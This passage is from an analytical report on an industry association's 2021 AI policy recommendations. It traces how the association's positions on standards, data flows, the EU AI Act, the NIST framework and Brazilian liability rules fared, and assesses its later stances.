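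ITI wants agreement mainly for economic reasons. Like the Brookings report, it warns that divergent rules put the benefits of AI at risk. ITI gives no figures, but suppose 20 countries each require their own test of a hiring product, at $50,000 a test. The maker would pay $1 million, instead of $50,000 for one test that all 20 accept. That is a negligible expense for a company with sales of $2 billion, but it is half the revenue of a company with sales of $2 million, which would probably sell in only a few countries. Divergence may therefore hurt small companies, and customers in small countries, more than it hurts most of ITI's members.

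Different rules also have benefits, however. Governments can compare results and copy what works, whereas a mistake in a common rule affects everyone. This matters most when risks are poorly understood, and ITI told NIST in 2021 that AI harms were "still largely undetermined". ITI asks for "interoperable" rules, not identical ones, which leaves some room for variety. For example, the 20 countries could keep their own laws on hiring and still accept each other's test results.

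### Data across borders

ITI also asks governments to let data flow freely across borders and to avoid localisation rules, which make companies store or process data within a country. It argues that fair and accurate models need large, diverse data sets. A skin cancer model trained only on patients in Norway, for example, would probably do worse in Nigeria. Localisation can also force a company to pay for computing facilities in each country.

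Governments have reasons to want control over data flows, though. Once medical records leave a country, foreign intelligence agencies may be able to read them, and the patients may have no remedy in court. In July 2020, eight months before ITI's document, the EU's highest court struck down an arrangement that thousands of companies used to send personal data to the United States, largely because of such concerns. ITI asks for data flows to be "protected" as well as free, but most of the dispute is about how much protection is enough and who should decide, and ITI does not answer either question.

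ITI's enthusiasm for federated learning also weakens its case for cross-border data flows. If hospitals in different countries can train a shared model with "minimal loss of accuracy" while keeping their records in place, good models depend less on sending records abroad. A government that wanted to keep health records at home could cite ITI in support, although federated learning does not suit every task and model updates still have to cross borders.

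### Who writes the standards

ITI prefers to reach agreement through global, voluntary, industry-led standards. It singles out SC 42, the joint AI committee of the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) and the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC), and in particular the committee's work on a standard for managing AI. ISO and IEC published that standard in December 2023 as ISO/IEC 42001. An organisation that follows it sets a policy on AI, assigns responsibilities, assesses risks and keeps reviewing its own processes. Outside auditors can certify that the organisation does this, but the certificate does not show that any particular product is accurate or fair.

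Industry has a good claim to a large role in setting standards, since companies know most about how their systems work and a standard that nobody can follow is useless. But standards for AI also involve choices about values. For example, a committee defining a fair hiring tool could require it to accept equal shares of male and female applicants, or to wrongly reject equal shares of qualified men and qualified women. If the share of applicants who are qualified differs between men and women, a tool can generally meet both requirements only by accepting unqualified applicants from one group at a higher rate.

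Engineering cannot settle which of these is fairer. ITI said in September 2021 that there was "no real consensus" about fairness in AI. It wants standards that do not impose any one nation's culture, but a useful standard on fairness has to choose between competing views of what is fair.

The best evidence on who makes these choices comes from Europe, where a committee called JTC 21 writes AI standards for two private standards bodies, CEN and CENELEC. Euronews (2025) reported an analysis of the committee's 143 members by Corporate Europe Observatory, a group that campaigns against corporate lobbying. Companies and consultancies supplied 78 of the members (55%), and civil society supplied 9%. Microsoft, IBM, Google and Amazon, which have all been ITI members, together had at least 13, about as many as all of civil society.

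The European Commission (2025) told the group that the committee had more than 200 registered experts and that an industry majority was "a functional feature" of highly technical standards. It also pointed to funding for experts from civil society, universities and small businesses. The committee has made some effort to reach outsiders, including through a regular bulletin, CEN-CENELEC JTC 21's *Artificial Intelligence standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter* (2025).

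Corporate Europe Observatory took its complaint to the European Ombudsman, who investigates maladministration in EU institutions, and she opened an inquiry in September 2025, according to the Law Society of Ireland's *EU's AI standards process faces probe* (2025). According to the Ombudsman's summary, the group objected that the committee's minutes were not public and that the Commission had not required CEN and CENELEC to publish who the members were and whose interests they represented. The Ombudsman found no maladministration and concluded that the Commission reviews the standards meaningfully before approving them. But in *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI* (2026), published in November, she asked the Commission to ensure that the process becomes more open.

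International standards committees are unlikely to be easier for civil society to take part in than European ones. A campaign group that cannot afford to follow meetings in Brussels probably cannot afford to follow them around the world, and the EU's ombudsman has no authority over ISO.

### European or international standards

The EU AI Act gave the choice between European and international standards practical consequences. If a high-risk system meets a harmonised European standard, regulators presume that it complies with the part of the Act that the standard covers. The European Commission asks the European standards bodies for a standard, reviews the result, and publishes a reference to it in the EU's Official Journal. A company can comply another way, but it then has to show that its method is good enough.

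In September 2021, ITI objected to what looked like "exclusive reliance on harmonized European standards" in the Commission's proposal and urged the EU to use international standards. It also drew NIST's attention to the Commission's proposed power to write "common specifications" itself if European standards were missing or did not protect fundamental rights well enough.

Under ITI's position, a company that already follows an international standard would not have to repeat the work for Europe. The best counterargument is that a harmonised standard partly functions as law, so someone accountable to the EU should check that it protects the rights in EU law. SC 42, whose members come from many countries, including China, has no duty to make that check.

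CEN and CENELEC work with ISO and IEC and can adopt international standards as European ones, which brings the two sides closer. But for quality management they wrote a separate standard, EN 18286, although ISO/IEC 42001 already existed. The Act requires a company's quality system to ensure that its products comply with the Act, and ISO and IEC did not design ISO/IEC 42001 to do that.

The Commission announced on 19 October 2026 that the Official Journal had listed EN 18286, the first harmonised standard for the AI Act, according to Ingenieros.es' *La Unión Europea publica la primera norma armonizada* (2026). The other standards were still in development that month. The Commission had requested them in May 2023, as the European Parliament recounts, but CEN and CENELEC missed deadlines in April and August 2025. These delays were one reason the EU postponed its high-risk rules in 2026. Those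 for AI in regulated products will now apply from August 2028.

The delay supports ITI's warning that certification depends on having standards, but it counts against ITI's advice to look to standards before regulating. Europe's first standard took 41 months from the Commission's request, even though a law depended on it. International standards are not obviously faster, since SC 42 was already working on ISO/IEC 42001 in March 2021, 33 months before publication. A government that waited for a standard each time it found a gap in the law could leave people unprotected for years. The Commission had not requested standards for general-purpose models by October 2026. It refers developers to a code of practice instead, but following the code does not give them the presumption that they comply with the Act.

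## How ITI used the document, and how it was received

In the 15 months after it published the 2021 Recommendations, ITI made detailed submissions to the European Commission, the US standards agency NIST and the Brazilian Senate. ITI cited the document in its letter to NIST and attached it to its comments in Brazil. Its requests to the EU were similar to the document's recommendations. Several of the requests in these submissions later appeared in laws or official guidance, but it is hard to tell how much ITI influenced that.

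### The European Union

ITI filed its comments on the proposed AI Act on 6 August 2021, the day the Commission's feedback period closed. In its June 2022 slides for the Brazilian Senate, ITI said it was "generally supportive of the overarching approach" because companies would need a conformity assessment only for high-risk uses.

This fits awkwardly with the 2021 Recommendations, in which ITI argued against AI-specific laws, an argument it repeated a few slides earlier. The two positions do not strictly contradict each other, since ITI could think an AI law unnecessary and still prefer a risk-based law to one that treated every use alike. But ITI's reasons were probably tactical. By August 2021 the EU was very likely to pass some AI law, so ITI had more to gain from narrowing it than from opposing it. Brazil had not yet settled on an approach, so ITI could still argue against an AI-specific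 law there.

ITI's proposed definition of AI is its most specific request to the EU. The Commission wanted to cover software that was developed with techniques listed in an annex and could generate "content, predictions, recommendations, or decisions" for a set of human-defined objectives. ITI would have limited this to software that uses *models* developed with those techniques and added the OECD's phrase about "varying levels of autonomy". It also deleted "content" and replaced the set of objectives with an "intended purpose".

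ITI said that its version was closer to the OECD's, which is only partly true. The OECD also referred to a set of human-defined objectives, so ITI moved away from the text it was recommending on that point. The change could have mattered a lot, since a general-purpose model has no single intended purpose, and a program that only writes text or draws pictures mostly produces content. ITI may not have had such products in mind in 2021, more than a year before OpenAI released ChatGPT.

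ITI also left the list of techniques in place, although some of them involve no learning. So its amendment would not have achieved the focus on "software that learns" that it urged on Brazil. DIGITALEUROPE (2021), an association of technology companies in Europe, was more consistent. It called the definition too wide and criticised it for including logic-based and statistical approaches.

The final Act has no list of techniques. It covers machine-based systems that operate with varying levels of autonomy and infer from their inputs how to generate outputs. This wording closely follows the OECD's revised definition of November 2023. ITI therefore got the alignment it wanted, but with a broader OECD text that counts content as an output and allows for implicit objectives. In February 2025 the Commission published guidelines to explain the definition, as Hogan Lovells' *European Commission launches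 public consultation on high-risk AI systems* notes.

The definition was one of six concerns in ITI's 2022 slides. ITI listed these only as topics, but the table shows how the law changed on each.

| ITI's concern | Commission's proposal, 2021 | Adopted Act, 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Definition of AI | Software developed with listed techniques | Machine-based systems that infer how to generate outputs |
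| High-risk classification | Every use on the list is high-risk | Listed systems that pose no significant risk are exempt, unless they profile people |
| General-purpose software | No separate chapter | A chapter of duties for general-purpose models |
| Risk management | Developers must reduce risks as far as possible | Duties cover only risks that developers can reasonably reduce through design or information |
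| Standards and conformity assessment | European standards, with Commission specifications as a fallback | Largely unchanged |
| Enforcement | Fines of up to 6% of worldwide turnover for banned uses and 4% for most other breaches | Up to 7% for banned uses and 3% for most other breaches |

The changes on classification and risk management move towards what ITI favoured in 2021, when it asked for narrow rules that depend on context. The chapter on general-purpose models is the clearest defeat for industry. AIOTI, an association for connected-device companies, had argued that the Act needed no such section, because AI with no defined purpose does not fit a law based on the risks of particular uses. AIOTI described the problem fairly, but the same argument could equally justify the separate duties that the EU adopted for these models.

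The European Commission's proposed AI Act required training data to be "free of errors and complete", a standard no large data set meets. ITI told the Brazilian Senate that companies should be required to use error-free data sets only to the best of their abilities. The final EU Act has a similar qualification.

ITI also asked the Commission to clarify when developers may use sensitive personal data to look for bias. To find out whether a hiring tool discriminates against an ethnic minority, a developer generally needs to know which applicants belong to it, but privacy law restricts the use of that information. ITI wanted criteria for when such use is "strictly necessary". The final Act includes strict criteria. For example, the developer must show that other data, such as synthetic data, would not work, and delete the sensitive data after correcting the bias. The request was a useful addition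 to the 2021 Recommendations, in which ITI had mostly proposed removing personal information from training sets.

ITI also joined carmakers, insurers, garden machinery manufacturers and others in the *Joint Industry Statement on the EU AI Act*, which urged the European Parliament to "take the necessary time" over its draft report. The EU later postponed the high-risk duties, which probably helped many companies more than any change of wording. But late standards were a major reason for the delay, so it is weak evidence that the lobbying succeeded.

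### The US standards agency

In July 2021 NIST asked for advice on a framework to help organisations manage the risks of AI. Before ITI published the 2021 Recommendations, Congress had already decided that the framework would be voluntary, so the document did not influence that decision, which was probably the feature that suited ITI best.

In its reply of 8 September, ITI cited the 2021 Recommendations and expanded on their point about context. It said that the same algorithm can be nearly harmless in one product and dangerous in another, and that the kind of harm also varies. A factory system might malfunction and injure a worker, for example, while another system might deny a mortgage because of an applicant's attributes. NIST took a similar view in the framework it published in January 2023. Under "Map", one of the framework's four functions, organisations establish what a system is for,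 where they will use it and whom it could affect. The "Measure" and "Manage" functions build on that work.

ITI also asked NIST to treat trustworthiness as only one part of risk management. It worried that a framework about trustworthiness might leave out security and privacy, a strange example because NIST's request had listed both among the characteristics of trustworthy AI. NIST's final text is close to what ITI wanted. It describes the characteristics of trustworthy systems separately from the process for managing risk, and presents those characteristics as a way to reduce risk.

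ITI and NIST differed more on risks that nobody can yet measure. ITI wanted the framework to acknowledge these risks and offer reasonable ways to mitigate them "without limiting innovation". NIST agreed that many AI risks are hard to measure, but added that this does not show whether a risk is high or low. It also advised organisations to safely stop developing or using a system if its risks are unacceptable, for instance when severe harm is already occurring. NIST's position seems better, because ignorance about a risk is a poor reason to assume that a product is safe.

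ITI also recommended that NIST use "policy prototyping", in which companies and officials try out draft rules before adopting them. It cited a European trial by Open Loop as a success, but did not mention that Open Loop was a Facebook programme. NIST relied mainly on workshops and two public drafts. ITI had also asked for regular revision, and NIST accepted the need for this and planned a formal review by 2028.

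ITI told NIST that it wanted revisions because standards and best practices for AI were still under development, while those for cybersecurity had decades of experience behind them. That reason is awkward for the advice ITI had given governments six months earlier, which was to look to standards before regulating.

### Brazil

ITI used the 2021 Recommendations most fully in its submission to Brazil's commission of jurists. It repeated several passages almost word for word, but dropped the stricter of the document's two tests for new rules, "where absolutely necessary", and told the commission to regulate only "where gaps are identified". This resolved the 2021 text's ambiguity about which test applied.

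ITI also proposed wording for Brazil to enact, whereas in 2021 it had not proposed wording for any law. Its "accountability principle" would require organisations to adopt appropriate policies and measures to mitigate risks, and to update them where necessary. The wording closely resembles Article 24 of the EU's data protection law, but leaves out the significant requirement that organisations be able to *demonstrate* that they comply. ITI did call elsewhere for "demonstrable and verifiable" measures.

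ITI wanted the law to name outcomes, such as fairness and accuracy, without setting targets for specific metrics. It reasoned correctly that a single target would rarely suit every use. However, if a hiring tool wrongly rejected 5% of qualified men and 8% of qualified women, the employer under ITI's approach would monitor the gap and try to reduce it, but a regulator would have no clear basis for deciding whether 8% was acceptable. Setting targets for particular uses would avoid most of ITI's objection.

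#### Strict liability

The submission's longest argument is against strict liability, or liability without proof of fault. Suppose a hospital's software misses a tumour. Under fault-based liability, the patient has to prove that someone was careless, perhaps the developer in testing the software or the hospital in installing it. Under strict liability, she has to prove only that the system caused the harm or, in product liability law, that a defect in it did.

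ITI argued that so many people contribute to an AI system that it is unclear whom to treat as its producer. It gave the example of a programmer who makes a small improvement to open-source image recognition software, which somebody else later uses to detect tumours in MRI scans. ITI said that if the programmer were strictly liable, she and others like her would stop contributing.

This is a good argument against making *every* contributor strictly liable, but lawmakers can instead put the liability on the company that sells the finished system or the one that uses it. Carmakers are strictly liable for defects in cars with parts from hundreds of suppliers. ITI conceded that "complex value chains are not AI-specific". It also wanted liability to depend on each party's role and ability to control the risk, and a rule aimed at the seller or user would broadly do that.

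ITI added that no government, even in the EU, had pursued strict liability for AI, so Brazil would be the first. That was an overstatement. In October 2020 the European Parliament had asked the Commission to propose strict liability for operators of high-risk AI. The Commission did not do so, but in September 2022 it proposed extending the EU's no-fault rules on defective products to software, including AI. The EU adopted the extended rules in 2024 and exempted open-source software supplied outside a commercial activity. The new rules apply to products placed on the market after 9 December 2026.

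The Brazilian jurists rejected most of ITI's advice. In December 2022 they proposed an AI law covering all sectors, which would ban some uses and list others as high-risk. Suppliers and operators of high-risk systems would be strictly liable for harm to the extent they contributed to it. For other systems, the law would presume they were at fault unless they proved otherwise. The draft would rarely have applied to ITI's open-source programmer, who is usually neither a supplier nor an operator.

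In December 2024, the Senate passed a revised bill that dropped the special liability rule and left claims to existing consumer and civil law, roughly as ITI had recommended. However, Brazilian consumer law already makes companies strictly liable for many defective products and services, and the civil code does the same for some inherently risky activities. The bill also required judges to shift the burden of proof to the company when a victim could not reasonably prove her case. ITI therefore did not get the general rule of fault-based liability that it had praised in an earlier bill. The Senate's bill then went to the Chamber of Deputies, which could amend it.

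### Influence and reception

Similarities between ITI's requests and later laws do not show that ITI caused them. The Commission received 304 responses on the AI Act by the August 2021 deadline, according to JD Supra, and many made the same points. The European AI Forum's *Feedback to the European Commission's regulation proposal on the Artificial Intelligence Act* (2021), from seven national AI associations, also called the definition too broad. Keidanren's *Opinions on the Proposed European Artificial Intelligence Act*, from Japan's main business federation, called the definitions of prohibited and high-risk AI ambiguous. Bitkom (2021), a German digital industry association, wanted proportionate duties for high-risk uses.

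Telecoms companies took a similar line. The ETNO-GSMA position paper on European Commission proposal for an Artificial Intelligence Act (2021) welcomed the risk-based approach and the focus on how people use AI rather than on the technology itself. The Centre for Information Policy Leadership, a think tank with corporate members, mentions in its consultation response (CIPL, 2021) that it had published its own recommendations for risk-based AI rules in the EU on 22 March 2021. The date in the file name of ITI's document is one day later. Some large companies, such as Microsoft and Google, belonged to both ITI and DIGITALEUROPE, so several of these responses may partly reflect the views of the same firms.

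The EU adopted neither of the most distinctive parts of ITI's proposed definition of AI, the inclusion of "intended purpose" and the removal of "content". It did adopt an OECD-style definition and a narrower high-risk category, both of which had much wider support. This comparison is rough, but it suggests that ITI had little influence on its own. ITI may well have contributed to the combined pressure from industry.

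ITI's critics could also claim credit by the same method of matching requests to laws. In *Draft AI Act*, AlgorithmWatch asked the EU to rethink the risk-based approach, pay more attention to affected communities, and strengthen transparency and enforcement. The EU kept the risk-based approach, but the final Act gives people two rights that were not in the Commission's proposal, a right to complain to a regulator and, for many high-risk decisions, a right to an explanation.

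The 2021 Recommendations seem to have attracted almost no public response. There is no sign of press coverage, academic analysis or a reply from civil society, whereas several news outlets had covered the 2017 Principles. This may be partly because the European Commission proposed its AI Act a month later, which gave people a more important text to discuss.

The main evidence that anyone outside ITI read the document is a copy in NIGP's document library, under a file name that begins with "Carnegie Mellon". The library's summary mentions skills, research, data and regulation, but leaves out ITI's advice on government purchases, the part that most concerns procurement officials. The copy shows that somebody thought the document worth keeping, but it doesn't show whether anyone followed the recommendations.

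### ITI's later positions

ITI's concern about conflicting laws has since become a domestic issue in the United States, where states have passed their own AI laws. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a moratorium on state AI laws from a budget bill. In June 2026 a bipartisan group in the House proposed overriding such laws for a shorter period (Kelley, 2026, *Lawmakers propose AI framework that would preempt state laws for 3 years*). According to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026), another trade association, CCIA, was leading the industry's campaign for a single set of rules, while Congress considered a federal "floor" that would set minimum duties and let states go further.

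ITI still favored uniform rules in the federal framework for frontier AI that it announced on 7 December 2026, but it may seek them by different means than in 2021. It could only ask sovereign countries to cooperate and use common standards, whereas Congress can override state laws. Doing so would give companies more certainty but would also end most of the experimentation that different state laws allow.

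The larger change is in what ITI wants governments to regulate. In 2021 it wanted rules based on how AI is used, but frontier AI is a category of technology, and a safety framework for frontier models has to apply before anyone knows all their uses. ITI could reconcile this with its 2021 procedure by arguing that existing law leaves a gap for these models. That would be reasonable, but ITI would also be conceding that judging risk by use is not enough.

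ITI presented the framework as a proposal from "the technology industry". ITI no longer speaks for all the leading developers, because Anthropic had decided by September to leave.

In 2021 ITI asked lawmakers to distinguish between the parts of an AI system, and it has also become more precise about those parts since then. It has published a paper on the AI "technology stack", and Flynn (2026) referred the US Senate Banking Committee to it in written testimony that June. Flynn described layers for infrastructure, data, model development and operations, and applications, with governance and security running through all of them. Lawmakers could use these layers to decide which duties each company should have, a question ITI largely left open in 2021.
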